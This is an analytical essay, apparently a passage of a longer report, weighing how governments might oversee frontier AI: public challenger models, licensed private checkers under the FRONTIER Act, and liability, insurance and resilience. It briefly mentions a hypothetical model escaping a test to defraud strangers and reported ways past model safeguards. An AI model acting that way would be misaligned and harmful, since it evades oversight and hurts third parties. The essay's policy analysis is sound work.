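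Defenders of the premise can answer that hired knowledge goes stale. An engineer who left a company two years ago has never used its current training methods, and usually can't disclose its trade secrets. A testing body would therefore need a steady supply of people who have recently left companies, some of whom will want to go back. These problems make hiring an imperfect source of knowledge, but they don't show that it is impossible. They also give governments a modest reason to build models, since engineers who spend part of their time training and altering models keep their skills current and are probably easier to recruit.

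Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Another public body, such as a university, could build the models and lend its staff to the overseer. The staff would also need experience with the right kind of model. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is the models' limited capability, rather than their training to refuse. Engineers who have only built models too weak to be dangerous will have learned a lot about training, but they won't have seen a model approach a dangerous threshold. The argument is therefore a good one for building small research models and altering open models, but a poor one for building a public frontier model.

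### What public builders have managed so far

Apertus is the best evidence of what a public institution can do. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which the team trained on 15 trillion words and pieces of words. Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $15 million at a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. The team estimates that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips once everything was working. It published the weights, the training code, the data preparation scripts and the intermediate versions of the models, so outsiders can check the team's account of the training and look for when an unsafe behaviour first appeared.

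Version 1.5, released a year later, added images and sound. The main training runs used about 2 million of the project's 9 million allocated chip-hours. The final run alone is therefore a poor guide to a programme's cost, which also includes experiments, later training and testing. The report names more than 100 people, though many presumably worked on the project part-time. CAISSI, by comparison, has 20 to 30 staff.

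The larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 56.7% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that Meta released in 2024, scored 57.1%. The Swiss team has shown that a publicly funded group can build a respectable model one or two years behind comparable private ones. The frontier models that worry governments are far more capable than either Apertus 1.5 or Llama 3.3.

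| Training run or threshold | Operations | Multiple of Apertus (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 | 15 |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days, at Apertus's speed per chip | 1.6 × 10^26 | 24 |
| Possible run in 2030, according to Belfield | 2 × 10^29 | 30,000 |

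The largest Apertus model is below the EU's threshold even with the extra training for version 1.5, and it took a third as many operations to train as a private model released more than two years earlier. Coles and colleagues mention planned data centres with 100,000 chips and power needs approaching a gigawatt, while the Apertus run drew a little over two megawatts. Alps, the supercomputer that the Swiss team used, has 10,752 of the relevant chips. If Switzerland gave the whole machine to one model, it could match GPT-4's training in about 100 days, but Belfield's 2030 run would take nearly 3,000 years. The machine also has other users, and during work on version 1.5, another project needed all of it for about two weeks and the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends.

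The United States has a much larger programme with a different purpose, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Several agencies contribute to the $5 billion programme (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). By October 2026 it had 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

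Genesis will include an open model, Genesis-Science-1, for work such as modernising old scientific code and running simulations. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that the national laboratories may need to run a model on their own computers and keep the same version for years, which they can do only if they hold the weights. An overseer would also want the weights, because without them it can't repeat an old test on a model that a company has withdrawn.

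However, a private company, Arcee AI, is leading the development. According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company will secure the computing, curate the data and train the model, while government scientists will supply material, define tasks, design evaluations and check the results. So most of what anyone learns from training the model will stay with Arcee. The government scientists will practise designing tests, which is closer to an overseer's work, but these tests concern a model's usefulness to researchers rather than its dangers.

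Other parts of the programme depend on companies for their models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* promises versions of frontier models tuned for the department, and AI agents built on the best models from American industry. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI will also provide models to the national laboratories. If the best-funded public AI programme in the United States still starts from private models, that is some evidence that doing without them would be hard.

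Belfield's proposal for a joint project is the main attempt to show how governments could reach the frontier. The project would begin with an agreed pilot, receive more funding if the pilot went well and eventually absorb the remaining private projects, so that frontier training took place at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. The countries taking part would gain access to scarce advanced chips. The plan depends on more computing continuing to produce better models, and Belfield accepts that there would be much less reason for it if methods that use less computing caught up. A large public laboratory would also be less necessary if one company let government staff work alongside its engineers, as the SAFE AI Act draft would in effect require.

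### Objections

**Cost** rules out some of these models but hardly matters for others. The Institute for Progress budgeted slightly less than $6 million a year for computing at a full-size CAISI. At $2.50 an hour, that would pay for well over 100 small research models of 7 billion weights, or for less than half of one Apertus run, but the centre would need most of the money for testing. Staff are scarcer than money. Engineers who spend a year keeping a large training run going can't examine the models that companies are about to release, and losing even five engineers would noticeably weaken a centre as small as CAISI is today.

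A second worry is that a government-built model is **one more dangerous thing to guard**. Members of Congress have asked Energy Department officials about adversaries reverse-engineering the Genesis models, FedScoop reported. The risk is slight for a small research model. Stealing an open model whose refusals have been removed would also add little danger, because a thief could remove them from the public version in an afternoon. But if testers train a model further on classified or otherwise dangerous material, they would have to protect it like any other weapons secret.

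The objection is much stronger for a frontier model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which corresponds to stopping criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The two highest levels concern attacks by states. A government might guard a model better than these companies did, and Belfield's plan would merge projects, leaving fewer places to guard. But the merger would come only after the pilot and the increase in funding. Until then, the public project would be an additional and unusually attractive target.

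Governments that build models also acquire a stake in the technology they are supposed to judge. A minister who has spent billions on a national model won't welcome a finding that models of its type are unsafe. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, partly because of a similar conflict. The stake can also come from partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors, and CAISI tests models from some of these companies.

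The usual reply is to put the builder and the judge in separate organisations. The United States already does this in a sense, because the Energy Department runs Genesis and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. But both departments answer to the same president, who has made Genesis a flagship policy. Belfield would separate the joint project from an international agency that monitors compliance, although that agency would both promote AI research and develop safeguards. Small research models create little conflict of interest, because careers don't depend on a $50,000 experiment and a testing body can publish an embarrassing result from one without endangering a national programme.

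The most direct objection to challenger models is that **an overseer relying on one official model can make the same mistake about every company**. Suppose an overseer builds a challenger, finds that it can't design a working computer virus, and concludes that models trained with similar amounts of computing can't either. That conclusion may be wrong for a company that has used different data or a better training method, yet the overseer would apply it to every company's model. Apertus, for example, was trained without text whose owners had opted out of AI training or material under restrictive licences. A company with other sources could end up with a model of the same size and quite different abilities. Companies would also learn what the official model was like and might adjust their own tests to agree with it, to avoid awkward questions.

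An overseer can reduce the danger by using several challenger models with different training data, preferably from different builders, and by investigating any disagreement. The overseer should also treat agreement as weak evidence, since two models built from much the same public text may well share the same fault. This is harder, because a busy official will be inclined to end the review when a company's result matches the official one.

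## The case for licensing private checkers

Several checkers with different methods are less likely to make the same mistake about every company than an overseer with one official model. The third camp wants governments to license such checkers and AI companies to pay for them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. They proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), while Clark worked at OpenAI, and updated it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Anthropic would be one of the customers, so Clark has an interest in how the scheme turns out.

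Hadfield and Clark object that governments can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and so leave the details to companies and industry standards bodies. They also object that those bodies then settle questions voters might want a say in, such as how much risk to accept for a more useful product. Under the main international standard for managing AI, a business sets its own objectives for matters like fairness and then documents how it pursues them. The public can't easily get access to such standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing.

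### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark give the example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government sets a required outcome, such as high confidence that even the most skilled attackers can't get a model to help non-state groups make certain toxins, without specifying a test. It also announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed checker, and appoints a group of experts to decide who gets a licence. Firms that want one show the experts how they would test models, and the experts license several whose methods they trust.

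Each developer then chooses a checker and pays it. The checker turns the outcome the government has set into detailed requirements, tests the developer's models against them and can impose penalties. The developer can switch to another licensed checker that is cheaper or quicker. The government audits the checkers and suspends or revokes the licence of any that lets its clients fall short of the outcome. Checkers should therefore compete on cost and convenience but not on leniency, since they all have to achieve the same outcome.

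For this to work, the government has to know whether a checker is achieving the outcome. With driverless cars, it can count accidents. Hadfield (2026) relies on this in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* when arguing that officials can judge performance without knowing the best way to achieve it. But the most important outcome for frontier models is avoiding a catastrophe, and years without one are poor evidence that a checker is doing its job. Suppose the clients of a lax checker have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful one have a 0.5% chance. After five years, the lax checker still has a 90% chance of a clean record, against 98% for the careful one. Officials who waited for results would learn almost nothing, so they would have to examine the checkers' methods, which takes the kind of expertise the scheme was meant to reduce the need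 for.

Hadfield's closest existing example is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve those rules. FINRA shows that a private body can discipline an industry under public supervision. But it has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some critics think it has come to behave like a government agency, so it is weak evidence for the competitive part of the scheme.

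### A voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a licensed private checker would certify a developer and audit it once a year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding strangers.

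A voluntary scheme encourages companies to look for the most lenient checker. Ball proposes a collective penalty to discourage this. If a government commission revokes a checker's licence for negligence, every company the checker certified loses its legal protection, including those that behaved well. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid checkers known to be lax. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. That restraint may weaken the threat, because the commission will look for reasons not to revoke a licence when doing so exposes innocent companies to lawsuits.

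Ball also suggests ways to keep checkers independent of the industry they would recruit from. The law could make their staff sell any shares in AI companies, bar people who recently worked for a frontier company from checkers' boards, and cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. The commission's regular audits could look for conflicts of interest. None of these measures changes who pays the checkers, and the cap would keep out some of the people most likely to know how to elicit a model's hidden abilities.

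### What private checkers could do better

The clearest advantage of a private checker is that it can match the industry's salaries without asking a legislature to change the civil-service pay scale. If it employed 50 people at $500,000 each and other costs added 80%, the Institute for Progress's ratio for a government testing centre, it would cost $45 million a year. Two clients splitting that bill would pay $22.5 million each, less than 1% of a $3 billion annual AI budget. The money wouldn't depend on an annual vote in Congress, and a new administration couldn't simply cut it off.

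Hadfield and Clark put more weight on invention. Nobody yet knows how to establish that a frontier model is safe, so someone has to develop the methods, and most attempts will probably fail. Investors are used to backing five firms and expecting one to succeed, while a ministry that funded five teams and wrote off four would have to explain the waste. Checkers might build software that continuously samples a company's records, or train models to search for the odd strings of characters that get past another model's safeguards. An engineer at an AI company who had an idea for a better test could leave and sell it, and several companies could benefit.

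Hadfield and Clark write that developing such technology inside government "is just not what the public sector is good at". That seems too strong, since a public team developed AISI's Inspect software, which many private firms now use. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a government would be unwise to rely on one public team for all its new methods.

A market in licensed checkers could also cross borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms that check facial-recognition systems in three different ways. One country licenses all seven, while others license only those whose methods they trust. A company can then choose a checker that several countries accept and avoid a separate inspection in each. Governments can still set different standards, which may suit countries that would never agree on common rules. This could matter a good deal for AI, given how easily the White House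 interrupted AISI's access to American models. But the White House could give such an instruction to an American checker just as easily as to an American developer.

### Which payments keep a checker vigilant

A checker that invests in good tests has higher costs than one that doesn't, and companies may not welcome the problems it finds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to ask whether government payments could correct this. They simulated 50 checkers and 50 AI companies, with the government setting the payments from outside. The checkers and companies tended to copy others that were doing better and occasionally tried something new.

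Each checker first chooses to be diligent or lax. Diligence lowers its payoff by 1 unit. In the main example, a diligent checker has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and a lax one has no chance. Companies see which kind of checker they have before they act. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the checker is diligent. An unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, so it is more likely to win the market, but it runs a 60% risk of disaster. If a checker catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. With these numbers, everyone would be better off if companies were safe, but each company gains by being unsafe.

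Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying checkers. A "bounty" pays a checker only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every checker but takes the money back from any checker that fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the checkers' profits are as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent checker | Bounty, lax checker | Vigilant incentive, diligent checker | Vigilant incentive, lax checker |
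|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the checker is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under the bounty, a diligent checker deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it finds nothing to report and earns nothing. Checkers learn to be lax, and companies then behave as if there were no checkers. Under the vigilant incentive, the diligent checker earns 0.2 and the lax one earns nothing. Bova and colleagues found that many checkers became diligent and unsafe behaviour fell, although it didn't disappear. The top row shows why. Once companies are reliably safe, a checker can save money by becoming lax, and some companies eventually notice and return to unsafe behaviour.

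The vigilant incentive only works if the government finds out what the checkers missed. In the simulation it always does. If it instead discovered only a share q of the failures, a lax checker would keep its payment the rest of the time and earn 1.2 × (1 − q) on average. Diligence would be more profitable only if q were above 1/1.2, or 83%. If the payment were 4 units, the government would need to discover just over 25% of the failures. A government with poor information can therefore partly make up for it by paying more. However, Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments also keep checkers punishing companies when the risk is too small to justify the delay.

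Bova and colleagues also compared the market of private checkers with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching unsafe behaviour. The government prevented more of that behaviour because it never became lax. The market did better overall only because it slowed down fewer companies whose risks were worth taking. They add that this advantage matters little when an accident would do great harm to outsiders. Their results therefore favour private checkers more for moderate risks than for catastrophic ones, unless private checkers are better than the government at finding problems, a possibility the comparison excludes.

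### The idea reaches Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. CAISI would license checkers to judge whether companies followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years, could charge fees, and could pay experts more than the usual federal scale.

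The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the first audit would take place within a year of the law's passage, with another every six months. Companies would have to give checkers unredacted documents, and CAISI's director could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. A frontier company may release several models in six months, even though that is a short interval by the standards of financial auditing.

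An Illinois law already requires audits of large developers but doesn't license the auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects the law to start a race to the bottom, since companies choose and pay their auditors and will prefer those who cause the least trouble. Bullock thinks federal licensing could prevent this by setting minimum standards and rules on conflicts of interest. Under the draft, CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire a checker or for withholding records, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if the checker reported that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The company might be able to ignore the report.

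The two sponsors introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House sent it to two committees. The bill keeps the idea of licensed checkers but would apply it to far fewer companies.

| Provision | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed checker | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, both over three years |
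| How often the checker assesses risk management | Every six months | On a continuing basis |
| Who audits compliance with the company's framework | The licensed checker, every six months | An independent third party, every year |
| Who needs that compliance audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, both over three years |
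| Who grants licences | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The figures for the July bill come from its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the information on continuing assessments comes from a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would have needed a licensed checker under the draft, but under the bill it would need only the yearly audit, whose auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the company. That audit checks whether the company kept its own promises, so a company with weak promises could pass. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't bring in smaller companies later.

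For the largest companies, the bill is stronger than the draft in one respect, because it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a company must take corrective action. This partly closes the gap that Bullock found. The bill's detailed licensing rules also require an applicant to submit its tests, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping its methods up to date, and expert panels can advise on whether to grant a licence. Fathom, an organisation where Ball has been a fellow, praised the bill for letting competing checkers improve their methods instead of writing one test into law.

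The grounds for losing a licence closely resemble the vigilant incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke a checker's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe. The checker can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the company didn't act. A checker earns its fee whether or not it catches anyone, but it can lose its whole business by missing something. The penalty is so large that even a modest chance of discovery might keep a checker honest, provided it believes the Under Secretary would revoke the licence.

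The bill gives checkers a public standard to enforce, which a regulatory market needs, but the standard contains no measurable threshold. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. A lenient checker could pass a model by estimating its benefits optimistically, and the Under Secretary would struggle to prove the checker wrong. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A state that found the federal standard too vague therefore couldn't easily set a stricter one.

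### Boeing and the credit-rating agencies

Governments have relied on private checkers before, and two of the best-known cases ended badly. The first was aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees inspect designs on its behalf, because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

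The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated inspectors who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded and that government inspectors had repeatedly said so before the crashes.

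The credit-rating agencies were separate from the firms whose products they rated, but those firms paid them. A rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default, so the agencies were using prediction models to check financial products. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a security could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Financial rules steered many investors towards highly rated securities, which made a top rating valuable whether or not it was accurate. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that in 2006 one agency, Moody's, gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them.

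The rating agencies' models had underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. Competition made matters worse, because a stricter agency would have lost business to its rivals. The law also shielded the agencies from liability for bad ratings. Congress gave the SEC powers over the agencies in 2006, very late in the housing boom, and barred it from regulating their methods, so Hadfield and Clark are nearly right to say that there was no formal government oversight.

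Supporters of licensing can reply that the Boeing and rating-agency systems both lacked safeguards that supporters propose. Boeing's inspectors were its own employees, while the FRONTIER Act would make a checker prove its independence from the AI industry. The rating agencies had no public standard to meet and were in little danger of losing their official status for being wrong. In a regulatory market, a checker that won clients through leniency would lose its licence, and therefore all those clients, and rival checkers would have an incentive to report it. Clark and Hadfield also draw more hopeful lessons from private certification of medical devices and from the approved regulators of British lawyers.

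The reply works better for Boeing than for the rating agencies. Independence would have freed inspectors from pressure by their own managers, though it wouldn't have given the FAA more than 45 people to read the results. But licensing would keep some of the dangerous features of the rating agencies' arrangement. AI companies would choose and pay their own checkers. The June draft would also have protected checkers from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, much like the protection that Hadfield and Clark blame in the agencies' case. Without that protection, a firm with $45 million in revenue couldn't cover a billion-dollar disaster and might never enter the business. With it, a bad checker would have little to fear except losing its licence.

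That threat may be hard to carry out. Three agencies issued nearly all credit ratings, and closing one would have disrupted the markets. Hadfield and Clark picture a government overseeing five or ten checkers instead of a thousand companies, which would make its job much easier. But only five to ten American companies work at the AI frontier, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would probably exclude some of them. If there were five checkers, each would have only one or two clients and a strong reason not to offend them. With two checkers, closing one would leave half the industry unchecked. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. The bill's drafters seem to have seen the problem too, because Congress's audit office would monitor whether there were enough checkers, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

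A government that wants to revoke a licence also has to show that the checker did its job badly, preferably before anyone is hurt. It needs people who can read a favourable report on a new model, notice that the testers stopped too early, and defend that judgment against the checker's lawyers. Hadfield writes that the integrity of the scheme "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the checkers. Hadfield and Clark expect this to take fewer experts, or different ones, than regulating AI companies directly. But they accept that the government will need more in-house technical expertise than it has now, and that licensing private checkers may make those experts easier to recruit but won't remove the difficulty.

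## The case for keeping the government's role small

Licensing private checkers still requires a government that can tell a good test from a bad one. The fourth camp thinks the other three expect too much of the state, though its members have different reasons. Some doubt that officials can judge frontier models well enough to do more good than harm. Others fear what officials could do with that skill and the powers that go with it. A more expert agency would reassure the first group but might alarm the second.

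### Doubts about competence

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised another, Kenneth Arrow, for comparing real markets with ideal ones. Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, so a body that doesn't depend on profit should finance some of it. Demsetz replied that a fault in the market doesn't show that the government would do better. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, argues that supporters of licensing or auditing AI companies make the same mistake when they point to the companies' profit motive but neglect the government's weaknesses, such as its lack of technical expertise and slow reactions.

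Zhang adds that reformers often overlook a rule's downsides and compare AI with a world without risks. China's 2023 chatbot rules, for example, ban so many kinds of output that Zhang expects companies to make their chatbots refuse to produce a lot of harmless material.

This point about method is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle the outcome of the comparison, and Zhang doesn't claim to refute any particular proposal. Zhang's evidence for self-regulation is that it sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement and want it. That evidence applies to a chatbot that gives wrong answers, because customers notice and leave, but not to one that gives good answers to a terrorist, because ordinary customers never see those answers. The fourth camp also has to pass Zhang's test, by comparing real regulators with real courts and insurers.

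Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that testers can estimate a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model may behave differently for each of a nearly infinite range of inputs. If developers can't predict their own models' failures, Lyons sees no way for a government to certify a model as safe. This is a good argument against safety certificates but a weaker one against testing for a particular danger. A tester who watches a model break into an imitation hospital network has learned that it can do so, without having to predict anything else about it.

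The older argument comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, and its target was central economic planning:

1. Good decisions in a complex economy depend on knowledge scattered among many people.
2. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, and people can't pass it all on to a central authority in time.
3. Prices can tell people what they need to know about everyone else's circumstances.
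4. So the people on the spot should make the decisions.

Hayek illustrates the third premise with tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why the price rose. The Cicero Institute's *Rejecting AI Planning* applies the argument to AI, on the grounds that innovations come from many experiments in laboratories, start-ups and open-source communities.

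The first premise is only partly true of frontier models, since a handful of companies build them. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. Judging whether a model can help design a virus takes scientific knowledge, but a shipper can know which ships have empty space without it. The third premise fails because a model's price reflects what customers will pay and what the model costs to run, but not the risk that an attacker will use it to shut down a stranger's hospital.

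A follower of Hayek could reply that the harm a model does also depends on circumstances, such as which hospitals run old software and which suppliers sell DNA without checking the buyer. That knowledge is scattered among thousands of organisations, which is a good reason to leave many defensive decisions to them. But it isn't an argument against a central team that tests new models and warns those organisations what to expect.

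### Liability when harm is vast, rare or hard to trace

Lyons would rely on companies' own caution, backed by lawsuits. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model without a government order because its own tests had revealed dangerous hacking abilities. Lyons expects lawsuits to give companies more reason to be cautious and to show, case by case, which designs and uses cause injury.

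Relying on liability moves the need for expertise into the courtroom. In a negligence case, the court decides whether a reasonable developer would have run another test or added a safeguard, after hearing experts hired by each side. Strict liability makes the company pay however careful it was, so the court needn't judge its precautions, but it still has to decide whether the model caused the harm. Unlike a 30-day review, a court can take months and compel a company to hand over its records. But courts normally start work after someone has been hurt.

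Suppose a company could pay at most $100 billion in damages, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $100 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $300 million a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but lose the company money. If victims could trace the disaster to the model only one time in five, the expected payment would fall to $20 million. Tracing may be difficult, because an attacker can combine several models or run an open one on a private computer. The incentive to take precautions is weaker still because the disaster is rare, and a manager who stays for ten years has a 99% chance of leaving before it happens.

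Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* accepts that a company facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. It proposes that courts could add punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, in smaller cases that reveal the same carelessness, so that the company pays for the risk of a disaster before one occurs. In the example, courts would have to collect the missing $900 million a year, or $300 million from each of three smaller cases.

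That would correct the company's incentive, but it requires estimating the 1 in 1,000 chance, which is no easier for a judge than for a regulator. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so the smaller case would usually need to involve more than $30 million of harm to support a $300 million award.

Another gap in liability is that it gives developers little reason to do safety research that mostly benefits everyone else, even though it makes them pay for harm to others. A writer who wants liability at the centre of AI governance makes this point in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

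The fourth camp also disagrees about whether developers should be liable at all. The Cicero Institute would protect them from lawsuits over other people's illegal use of their tools, unless a tool was made mainly for illegal use. Ball's voluntary scheme would also protect them from such lawsuits, but only in return for an audit. The Cicero Institute's proposal would block many of the lawsuits that Lyons's argument depends on.

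### What an insurer would have to know

An insurer can charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. All three work with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

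Cyber insurance is a more recent precedent. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers struggled to assess the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s, and safety measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became standard as a result. So insurers may be able to improve safety without understanding a risk very well. But cyber insurers could learn from frequent attacks, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. An AI insurer would therefore need its own skilled testers, and would have to compete for them with governments and AI companies.

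Insurers may also refuse the largest risks. When American companies began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per reactor. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more and capped the industry's liability at the combined total. Insuring the reactors therefore gave the government a larger role, and the cap limited the liability that was supposed to encourage care.

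A company also has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a Californian policy report, concludes that insurance probably won't work without liability. But recent policy has moved away from liability. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's governor vetoed a bill centred on liability in 2024, then signed one centred on reporting in 2025.

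The best reply is that even limited, compulsory insurance would produce useful information. If a company's premium tripled after a new release, a legislator with no technical training could see that something was wrong. Hayek thought the price of tin worked in the same way, since buyers could respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. But the premium would be only as informative as the insurer's testing.

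### Who reads what companies disclose

California's S.B. 53 (2025) requires large AI companies to report their models' risks and the safeguards they use. That helps only if someone outside the company can judge the report. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which leaves few qualified people elsewhere to read these reports. Companies may also leave things out. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that even the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and cites several incidents from 2026 as examples of the risk.

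Supporters of disclosure can answer that one capable reader may be enough, and that rival companies have the skill and motive to find a weakness. In June 2026, another private company warned of a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, according to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026). Finding such a weakness from a written report would be much harder, because a report doesn't let its readers experiment on the model.

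Non-profit testers are another possible audience. Hatheway mentions METR, which evaluates frontier models and publishes its findings, but gets its early access and some of its computing from the companies that build them. Hatheway would like a network of independent institutes with secure funding. Governments would probably have to provide much of that money, so the institutes would be only a partial alternative to public expertise.

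### Defences in society at large

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers the most developed alternative. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think governments should prepare for harm instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. This preparation, which they call resilience, includes finding and fixing software flaws, restricting access to dangerous materials, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems.

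Kapoor and Narayanan defended the idea again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that models anyone can download are only months behind the frontier, so restrictions on leading companies gain a few months at most. If a restriction fails, a society that relied on it is unprepared. They also point out that freely available automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders gained from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

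Some people who reject Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI may still accept their policy. *AI is not normal technology* calls the view deeply wrong but says their conclusions may be correct, because a country that slows its own defences could fall behind its adversaries. The main difficulty is timing. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a small hospital may take months to install the fix, and a new vaccine usually takes longer still, so a restriction of a few months could matter a good deal. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

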